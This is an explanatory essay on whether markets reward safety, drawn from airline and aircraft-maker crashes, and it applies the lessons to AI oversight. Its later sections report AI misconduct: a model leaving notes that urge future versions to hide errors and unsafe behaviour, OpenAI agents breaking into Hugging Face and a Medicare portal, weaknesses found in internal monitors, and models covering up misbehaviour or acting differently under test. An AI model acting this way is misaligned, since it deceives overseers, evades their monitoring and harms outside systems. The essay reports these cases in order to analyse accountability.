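According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, ValuJet had failed to perform repairs properly, flown aircraft that it knew had serious maintenance problems and ignored the FAA's safety directives. The FAA shut the airline down after an intensive audit. Mead Jennings, writing in the trade press, reported that ValuJet had to give up two-thirds of its fleet and most of its 4,000 employees. This was a far heavier penalty than any in the studies of ordinary accidents, but the regulator imposed much of it, and nobody knows how many passengers would have left if ValuJet had kept flying.

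Airlines seem to have thought passengers cared about safety. ValuJet merged with another company and became AirTran. Reno Air, another low-cost airline, began announcing during flights that it had the newest fleet in the country, a rare case of an airline openly competing on safety. AviationPros' *Low fare airlines 10 years after ValuJet Flight 592* reports that low-fare airlines had generally flown old aircraft under little federal oversight, and quotes a view that the crash forced them to "either grow up or die". Closer oversight and the fear of losing customers would both have pushed them to become safer.

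Malaysia Airlines had a good safety record but became just as notorious in 2014. Flight MH370 disappeared in March with 239 people on board, and in July a missile shot down Flight MH17 over Ukraine, killing 298. *When lightning strikes twice* (Corbet, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2021) reports that the airline's shares fell by more than 20% each time. The airline cut its discount economy fares by about 7% after the first disaster and 11% after the second. Even so, traffic on its European routes fell by more than 16%. Economy traffic fell by 17% out of China, where most of MH370's passengers came from, but by less than 5% within Malaysia. In August the government announced that it would nationalise the company.

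These figures leave out tickets bought directly from the airline, and the company had been struggling financially for years. Still, they show that passengers can desert an airline in large numbers, in this case after one disaster that nobody could explain and another caused by a missile on a route that many other airlines were also using. Passengers left without waiting for evidence that the airline had been careless, so airlines may not be able to avoid such losses by being careful.

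### Aircraft makers and the DC-10

An aircraft maker sells to airlines, whose engineers know far more about aircraft than passengers do. Market discipline might therefore work better on makers than on airlines. The main test case is the DC-10, a wide-body jet built by McDonnell Douglas.

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. According to Rose, McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its share value, or roughly $100 million, within four days. It lost another 10% when the FAA withdrew the aircraft's certificate, which grounded every DC-10 indefinitely. Later reports identified improper maintenance as the likely cause, and the shares recovered at least part of the loss. Estimates of the net effect depend heavily on the dates chosen. Andrew Chalk found a fall of 14% to 22%, but when Gordon Karels tried to reproduce this, his results ranged from a 1% gain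 to a 21% loss, and none were statistically significant.

The grounding also hurt airlines. American's shares fell 2% after the crash, a drop small enough to be chance, and 5.3% on the news of the grounding. Shares in other airlines that flew DC-10s fell 2.9% on that news, and shares in airlines without DC-10s did not fall.

Rose therefore doubts that the case shows the power of reputation. The FAA could make McDonnell Douglas redesign the aircraft before selling any more, and investors may have been pricing in that expense. The first 10% fall came before the FAA withdrew the certificate, which suggests that reputation mattered, but investors may already have expected the FAA to act.

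Passengers avoiding the DC-10 don't seem to have caused the maker's losses. In *After the Crash* (1983), Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso compared market shares on 18 routes for the six months before and after the disaster and found no detectable resistance to flying on the plane. They had no data on fares, so they could not rule out that airlines had cut prices to keep passengers.

On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and early reports blamed the design of its hydraulic system. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1992), in *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash*, used travel agents' reservations to measure how many people avoided the aircraft. In the first two weeks, about one in three travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another type. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of normal, even though airlines had not made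 DC-10 flights cheaper than others.

The crash hardly affected McDonnell Douglas's share price. The shares fell nearly 7% that day, but the crash happened after the stock market had closed, and the company had announced unexpectedly large losses the same day. On the next trading day the shares fell 0.9%, while the market fell 0.7%, and over the following week they rose. The regulator had grounded the fleet in 1979 but did not do so this time, which supports Rose's suspicion that the 1979 grounding mattered more than the crash that led to it.

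Studies of larger samples have had mixed results. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that makers lost an average of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft itself, and argued that regulation and lawsuits couldn't explain the whole loss. But Rose notes that Chalk's sample had only 19 such accidents, including the 1979 crash, and that the losses for Boeing and Lockheed were not statistically significant. Chance and Ferris found no effect on makers in 46 accidents, but they didn't separate them by cause.

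### What newer studies have found

Studies from the past decade or so have not overturned these results. In *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues examined 610 incidents worldwide between 1995 and 2019, which killed 12,692 people. Airlines' share prices fell sharply in the days after an incident and became more volatile, especially when many people had died. The extra volatility disappeared within sixty days. After incidents from 2005 onwards, share prices fell and then rose substantially over the next two months.

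Akyildirim and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Walker and colleagues, who found larger immediate losses than Borenstein and Zimmerman had. Across 138 disasters between 1962 and 2003, American airlines' shares fell 2.8% within one trading day and aircraft makers' shares fell 0.8%. Ho and colleagues found that rival airlines' shares rose somewhat after crashes that killed few people but fell after the deadliest ones.

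Two recent studies disagree about whether airlines lose market value after accidents. Alcaide and colleagues found that airlines lost value after fatal crashes, whatever the cause, while aircraft makers did not, but they studied only eight accidents. *Turbulence Ahead?* (Businskyte, 2025), a master's thesis, found no significant average reaction to accidents worldwide from 2015 to 2025. An average can hide a strong reaction to a few accidents, and investors seem to react when failures accumulate at one company. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) found a significant fall in Boeing's shares around eight incidents in the first half of 2024, when the company was already under scrutiny over the 737 MAX.

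Bookings after the accidents of 2025 are harder to interpret. A week after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad in June, a travel agent said in NDTV's *The Psychological Impact Of A Plane Crash* that new bookings were down 30% to 35%, but attributed part of the fall to the conflict between Israel and Iran.

Delta's chief executive told The Independent that bookings and corporate travel stalled almost immediately after an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January, though consumer confidence was also weakening. Insurance Journal reported that the number of passengers passing through airport security in the first three weeks of March was still projected to be 4.9% higher than a year earlier. If the collision did reduce Delta's bookings, Delta lost business because of an accident on a competitor's flight. The more an accident makes passengers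 afraid of flying with any airline, the less an airline gains over its rivals by avoiding accidents.

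## How flying became safe without rivalry over safety

Flying has become extremely safe even though airlines hardly ever compete on safety before an accident happens, by being safer than their rivals and charging more for it. The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, treats the lack of such competition as a puzzle, because economic theory predicts that rival airlines will offer quite different levels of safety. In practice, statisticians usually can't tell apart the safety records of similar airlines in the same region, and airlines seldom mention safety in their advertising.

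### Why airlines should differ on safety

Two airlines that fly the same route at the same times, with equal safety and service, can compete only on price. Each undercuts the other until fares barely cover costs. If one becomes safer and the other stays cheaper, they attract different passengers, and both can charge more than their costs.

In Savage's model, each passenger picks the flight with the highest value of:

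v − θ × r − p

Here v is what the trip is worth to the passenger, r is the risk of a crash on that airline and p is the fare. The passenger would pay θ to reduce that risk by one unit, and θ differs from person to person.

Suppose the risk of dying is lower by one in a million on the safer airline. Passengers' values of θ are spread evenly between $5 million and $20 million, so they would pay between $5 and $20 extra for the safer flight. Each passenger costs the safer airline $105 and the other airline $100. Savage's formulas then give the fares at which neither airline could earn more by changing its own price:

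safer airline: [2 × 105 + 100 + (2 × 20 − 5)] ÷ 3 = $115

cheaper airline: [105 + 2 × 100 + (20 − 2 × 5)] ÷ 3 = $105

The fares differ by $10, so the two-thirds of passengers who would pay more than that for the extra safety choose the safer airline. It carries 200 of the 300 passengers and earns $10 on each, or $2,000. The cheaper airline carries the other 100 and earns $5 on each, or $500. If the cheaper airline became as safe as its rival, both would cut their fares to $105 and earn nothing. Profit margins also grow as the gap in safety widens, so the model predicts that airlines will make that gap as wide as they can.

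### Why they don't

The model works only if passengers' preferences differ widely. If everyone in the example would pay between $9 and $11 for the extra safety, the cheaper airline would have to sell tickets below cost and would leave the route. Savage thinks preferences probably differ enough, since some people cycle without helmets or buy cars with fewer safety features. But he knew of no study that had measured this among airline passengers.

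A more serious problem is that passengers don't know r. Any one airline crashes so rarely that passengers can learn little from its record, and the crashes that do happen often have bizarre causes. Passengers can't easily judge safety by the service, either. A pair of studies found that regional airlines with more customer complaints also had more safety incidents, but found no such link among nine major airlines. Because passengers can't tell which airline is safer, the safer airline in the example can't recover the extra $5 it spends on each passenger, and a careless rival can keep its savings until its accidents start costing it money.

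Airlines don't know precisely how safe they are. Savage draws on the psychologist James Reason, who compared an airline's defences against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. A manager who removes one slice to save money can't tell how much the risk has risen, so it is hard to offer a chosen level of safety at a chosen price. Airlines find it easier to compete on schedules and frequent-flier points, which anyone can compare. Federal rules also forbid the least safe options.

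Savage observes that airlines seem to do more than the law and their own repair bills require, although this reasoning might lead one to expect the bare minimum. Savage suggests that passengers can recognise a notorious airline even if they can't rank the ordinary ones. People also dread air crashes. In a 1970s survey about 30 common risks, commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. So passengers may demand a very high standard from the whole industry but be unable to reward the best airline.

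On intercontinental routes, passengers can sometimes choose between airlines whose safety clearly differs. Between 2000 and 2007, the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditionally rich countries, 1 in 2 million on airlines from newly industrialised countries and 1 in 800,000 on airlines from the rest of the developing world. Savage suggested studying whether the less safe airlines have to charge lower fares, which would be a good test of the market argument, but he cited no study that had done so.

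### The taboo on safety advertising

In the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, Pan Am ran a campaign to assure travellers that it was secure. This broke the airlines' old rule against hinting at danger in advertisements. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino cites an aviation security expert, Glen Winn, who said the disaster finally convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

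Aircraft makers observe a similar taboo. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Gupta 2020), a summary of Will Hunt's report on AI in aviation, mentions an Airbus advertisement that implied its planes were safer than Boeing's. Many airlines objected strongly, and Airbus withdrew it. The airlines had good reason, because many fly both makes and none wants passengers to think about crashes. According to Savage, an airline that wants credit for its safety has to hint at it, for example by advertising how experienced its mechanics are.

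The taboo deprives passengers of information and makes it harder for the safest airlines to profit from being safe. But it also means that airlines lose much less by telling each other what went wrong. If they sold tickets by claiming to be safer than their rivals, each would have a reason to hide its mistakes and keep its best safety ideas to itself. Airlines also gain from a competitor's safety, since a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them.

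### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett of MIT, who also studied the DC-10 crashes, measures safety as a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a flight. His worldwide figures, reported in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, include deaths from deliberate attacks.

| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
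| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. In the safer countries, including the United States, China and most of Europe, it was about 1 in 80 million in the latest period. In the least safe group it was 36.5 times as high as in the safest.

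IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, including 241 on one Air India flight. That was worse than usual, but there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

In his research, Barnett measured the trend but didn't try to explain it. He suggests the causes include collision-avoidance systems and other technology, extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

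### Approval and investigation

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that FAA certification covers the staff and practices of the companies that design, build and maintain aircraft, as well as aircraft designs and airlines. In Savage's model, certification limits r. Passengers don't need to work out which airline has skipped maintenance, because an airline that the FAA catches skipping it can lose the right to fly.

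Investigations then let every airline learn from an accident at one of them. Because the NTSB is independent, it can blame the FAA itself, as it did after the midair collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* lists 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army, whose helicopter was involved.

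Other countries have promised to investigate accidents under the Chicago Convention, an international treaty, but many do it badly. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate of any region, the figure was 19%. A country without money for investigators may also lack good runways, so these figures don't prove that missing reports cause accidents. The former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the best completion rate, 81%, but their accident rate in 2025 was about twice the world's.

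### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

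The FAA responded by paying for a national reporting system, which opened in April 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA doesn't punish pilots. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. Two experts screen each report within three days (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). If they find a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it. Analysts remove anything that could identify the people or companies involved, and NASA publishes many of the reports in a database.

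People who report their own mistakes need protection. The FAA promises not to use the reports as evidence to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the fine or licence suspension for someone who broke a rule unintentionally, if they reported it to NASA within 10 days and the FAA hadn't found them in violation in the previous five years. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a personal incentive to report it.

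The system has received over 2.3 million reports in 50 years and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month. It has sent out over 8,150 alerts. NASA says it contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Sharing data between rivals

In 1997 American airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. A presentation by the team lists both Boeing and Airbus as members. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins says the group decided early that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their safety data openly.

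Much of the data comes from flights on which nothing went wrong. Flight recorders store thousands of measurements, and analysts can see, for example, that aircraft are approaching a particular runway too fast or badly aligned. They can then warn airlines before a landing accident happens. By 2016, operators that accounted for 99% of American airline operations were voluntarily giving safety data to the FAA's data-sharing programme (NHTSA, 2016).

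The airlines join the programme voluntarily, but FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* explains that the regulator's inspectors ask whether each airline has considered the risks the programme has identified. If an airline hasn't, the inspectors may watch it more closely.

The safety team set out to cut the American fatality rate by 80% in ten years. According to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, the team reported that the rate had fallen 83% by 2007. This is faster than the worldwide halving each decade, but the team was judging its own work, and a few crashes can change the American rate a great deal.

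The Washington collision shows how such a system can fail. A plane had earlier come within 200 feet of a helicopter near the same airport and had to abort its landing. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, a working group formed after that near miss recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, and the FAA did neither. NTSB (2026) also criticised the FAA and the Army for failing to share and analyse data on the risk of such collisions. Reports of near misses prevent accidents only if someone with the power to act on them does. Passengers could not have put much pressure on the FAA by switching airlines, because every airline at the airport used the same air traffic control.

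Higgins proposes a similar body for AI. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers, and the reports would go to the company and to a shared organisation that looks for patterns. AI companies that want to win customers by being safer than their rivals would have more to lose from these reports than airlines do from theirs, unless the organisation hid the companies' names, as NASA does.

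### What happened when airlines began to compete on price

For forty years American airlines could not freely compete on price. A federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. It let in no new national airline after 1938. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended these controls on domestic flights but left the FAA's safety role in place (Borenstein and Rose, 2014, *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*).

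Deregulation is therefore a useful natural experiment, because price competition increased sharply while safety regulation continued. If price competition leads airlines to neglect safety in ways that regulators can't prevent, accidents should have become more common after 1978.

Rose reports that accident rates kept falling after deregulation, along roughly the same trend as before. The risk of death for a passenger on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn compared accidents by cause, because an airline that was cutting corners should have more equipment failures and pilot errors. At the established airlines, accidents per departure fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and those that began with equipment failure fell by 71%. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between major overhauls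 after deregulation, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down.

Better aircraft might have hidden some harm from competition, since nobody knows how fast accidents would have fallen without deregulation. Accident rates in 1987–1990 were slightly above the earlier trend, though Rose thought this could be chance. Still, any harm must have been small compared with the improvement in safety.

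Lower fares probably also saved lives on the roads, because some people flew instead of driving. One study estimated that this saved about 1,700 lives a year. Rose found this implausibly high, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save over 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who had died on US airlines in any one of the previous ten years.

### New airlines and small airlines

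The figures for new airlines are less reassuring. Barnett and Mary Higgins compared 19 jet airlines that entered the market after deregulation with the established ones. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on new ones, more than 13 times as high.

This gap depends on very few events. Only three of the 19 new airlines had passenger deaths on domestic flights, with one fatal accident each, and together they carried relatively few people. The new airlines look no worse on measures with more data. Most studies found no significant difference between new and established airlines in total accident rate, and one found that the new airlines' rate was less than half as high after adjusting for other factors. FAA inspectors also rated the two groups about the same.

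New airlines may still have been less safe in some respects. Oster and Zorn found that the newer jet airlines had 0.60 pilot-error accidents per million departures, against 0.16 for the large established ones. Rose's own research found that airlines with more experience had fewer fatal accidents. Savage adds that airlines that entered in the early 1990s, a group that would include ValuJet, had noticeably worse records than established airlines.

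Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, offer some of the best evidence that rules make flying safer. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for their pilots, training and maintenance, and for the first time listed the minimum equipment they had to carry. Deaths per passenger fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the kinds the new rules would be expected to prevent.

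Limited evidence suggests that private supervision can also work. In the 1970s, most commuter airlines were far more dangerous than jet airlines, but those in the system run by Allegheny, a larger airline, had a safety record as good as the jet airlines'. Allegheny had its own reputation to protect, and a large company that knows how aircraft work can insist on safety from a small one much more effectively than a passenger can.

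### Thin profits and accidents

Competition can also affect safety by leaving airlines with less money. Rose studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents the following year. An operating margin five percentage points higher, for example 10% instead of 5%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones.

The link between higher profits and fewer reported incidents was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. For the smallest in the sample, the same rise in margin was associated with about 20% fewer reported incidents, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow money in a bad year, and the FAA may watch them more closely.

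Later research partly supports this. A study of American airlines from 1980 to 2002 again found the link at smaller airlines but not at major ones. In Canada, however, smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents, as did those whose debts exceeded their assets. Those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. A high margin can mean that an airline is financially healthy, or that it is saving money on maintenance.

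An airline close to bankruptcy has more reason than most to take risks with safety. Cutting maintenance saves money now, while any resulting accident may not happen for years, and by then the company may no longer exist to pay for it. A company that expects to fail also has little reason to protect its reputation, so market discipline is weakest for the airlines most tempted to neglect safety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

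Although Boeing sells to expert buyers, its rivalry with Airbus contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

In December 2010 Airbus began offering the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought from Boeing, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Weeks later Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because it could deliver an updated 737 much sooner than a new aircraft.

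The larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the new model without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and let it act on data from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both crews lost control.

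A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to put costs and schedules first. It also blamed the FAA, which had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and didn't fully understand the MCAS software. The airlines got the lower fuel bills and cheap training they had asked for. They could easily compare manufacturers on those two things but not on the danger in the software.

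Boeing disputed part of this account. It told The New York Times in 2019 that a development process lasting several years could not fairly be called rushed. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first insisted that the company had followed its normal design and certification procedures, then told Congress that it had made mistakes. After the committee's report, Boeing said it had learned hard lessons and had changed how it managed safety. Boeing's point about speed has some merit, since the MAX took almost six years from launch to its first airline flight. But it doesn't answer the complaint that Boeing shaped the design around avoiding simulator training.

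The crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. Airbus delivered 863 aircraft in 2019 and Boeing delivered 380. Muilenburg lost his job. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to its airline customers, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

Regulators imposed much of this penalty by grounding the aircraft, which meant that Boeing could not deliver it and had to compensate airlines that could not fly theirs. Customers could not easily switch, because only Airbus sold a close alternative in large numbers and it had years of orders waiting. Ryanair ordered 75 more MAX jets in December 2020, soon after American regulators cleared the aircraft to fly. Boeing's problems continued despite the losses. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators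 found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing.

### AI in aviation

In a 2020 report, Hunt examined whether competition would push aviation companies into using AI before it was safe. Aviation is a good test because profit margins are thin and automation could cut costs. Hunt found a slow race to the top, based on interviews and a study of how companies were using AI. Companies were trying it in maintenance planning, route planning and advice to staff, but not to control aircraft. Preliminary findings suggested that the military was even more cautious. Hunt saw little sign that competition would override safety.

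So far, events have supported the prediction. Claims Journal's *LaGuardia Crash Bolsters Case for Using AI in Air Control Towers* (2026) describes AI tools that help air traffic controllers handle growing traffic, but notes that cockpits still require humans. Flight crews have campaigned against plans for single-pilot flights, so airlines face opposition from their own staff as well as regulators.

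"Race to the top" seems a generous name for this. Gupta's summary gives other reasons for the slow pace: certification is slow and delays any return on investment, there is no agreed way to show that such systems are safe, and companies are waiting for standards before they sell them. A company that needs approval to sell a product and doesn't yet know how to get it will be cautious even if its customers are indifferent to safety. People in the industry also have an interest in describing it as careful, and two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed shortly before the report came out. The plane's MCAS software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but it was automation that a manufacturer had introduced under competitive pressure.

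Hunt does see a role for competition. Companies that pay early for testing and verification should be able to use AI in critical systems sooner than their rivals, once regulators allow it. They would gain this advantage by meeting the regulator's standard first, so it depends on the regulator setting a demanding standard.

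## Whether buyers can see a failure

Passengers know little about an airline's safety until one of its planes crashes, but they hear about a crash within hours. Market discipline requires at least that knowledge, because customers can't punish a failure they never learn of.

Three things have to happen before a failure can affect sales. First, somebody has to notice that something went wrong. Then somebody has to trace it to the product rather than to the user or bad luck. Finally, the news has to reach people who are deciding what to buy.

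A plane crash passes all three, but a car defect can fail at the second. In some small cars that General Motors sold in the 2000s, the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The crashes were visible, but each one looked like an ordinary accident. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, about a decade after its engineers first came across the fault, and until then buyers had no reason to avoid them. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

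### Who notices when an AI model fails

Some failures are obvious to the user. A programmer sees that the code doesn't run, and a lawyer who looks up an invented court case finds that it doesn't exist. The market argument is strongest for failures like these, which are the ones Daniela Amodei's customers complain about. But someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may never learn that the answer they got was wrong. It can also be hard to trace a failure to the company that made the model, since many companies build products on somebody else's model. A customer who gets bad advice from a bank's chatbot may not know who made the model behind it, although the bank, which chooses the supplier, does know.

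Some other failures are visible only to the developer. AI companies often use their most advanced models internally before selling them, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that outside regulators may not be able to see what those models do. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an example from training, in which OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Customers could not have discovered this, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish it.

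Some failures may go unseen by anyone. Developers rely on monitoring software to catch misbehaving agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists two exercises from 2026 in its *Updates*, the first at Anthropic and the second at OpenAI. In each, testers spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Testing before release can't rule out such failures, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Regulators can't see these failures any more easily than customers can, so the problem isn't an argument for rules over markets.

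### What companies have disclosed

A buyer can read a model's system card, but the company that sells the model picks most of the tests in it. The card also comes out at the same time as the model, so it can't cover what goes wrong once millions of people are using the model.

To learn of AI failures, buyers depend on companies admitting to them. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this prompted a series of similar admissions. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

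News of a failure can travel slowly, as one of the incidents shows. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Since even the government that runs the portal didn't know for about three months, a company choosing between OpenAI and a rival during that time could not have taken the breach into account.

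The published cases may also be incomplete. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Someone comparing AI companies can't easily tell whether the state counts incidents differently from OpenAI or OpenAI left many out.

Murdick and Vogel wrote in *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* (2025) that the United States had no systematic way of learning from AI failures. They proposed compulsory reports of high-risk incidents and a confidential system for voluntary reports that would not lead to punishment. Confidential reports could help engineers prevent repeat failures, as near-miss reports do in aviation, but they would not help buyers if they left out the companies' names.

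### What state laws require

California and New York passed transparency laws for AI developers in 2025, and Illinois followed in early 2026, all with Anthropic's support. Dario Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers of AI would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. It seemed better to make companies disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and to use that evidence to write stricter rules later.

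California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an ordinary incident.

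SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. An agent that breaks into a health portal and injures nobody may not fit any of these descriptions.

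Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to state officials. California exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The reports may help the state decide what to regulate, but buyers won't learn from them which company's model failed. The published plans and model reports are more useful to buyers, though the companies write those themselves.

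Dario Amodei argues that transparency is no longer enough. He wants companies to report incidents promptly in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also proposes FAA-style testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

### Outside testers

IIHS can buy a car from a dealer, crash it and publish the grade without the manufacturer's permission. Anyone can test an AI model in roughly the same way once it is on sale. But some failures show up only in training records, monitoring logs and unreleased models, which outsiders can't buy. AI companies can therefore limit what testers examine, a power carmakers never had over IIHS.

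In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms Anthropic announced for METR in October. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers.

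| | IIHS | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any car on sale | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six staff for four months, with selected models and data, and employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Choice of tests | Designs its own and uses the same ones on every car | Controls its own methods and criteria | Examines four agreed claims, such as that training did not reward subversion |
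| Right to publish | Publishes every grade | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

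Critics thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff can reveal problems that an outsider wouldn't know to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. thezvi agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment but welcomes them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. ITPro, by contrast, attributes the move to political pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the White House Accord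 on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to outside assessment. Neither thezvi nor ITPro mentions customers asking for such assessment.

The right to publish was harder to agree on. In September, both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's newer partners do need its approval to publish, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

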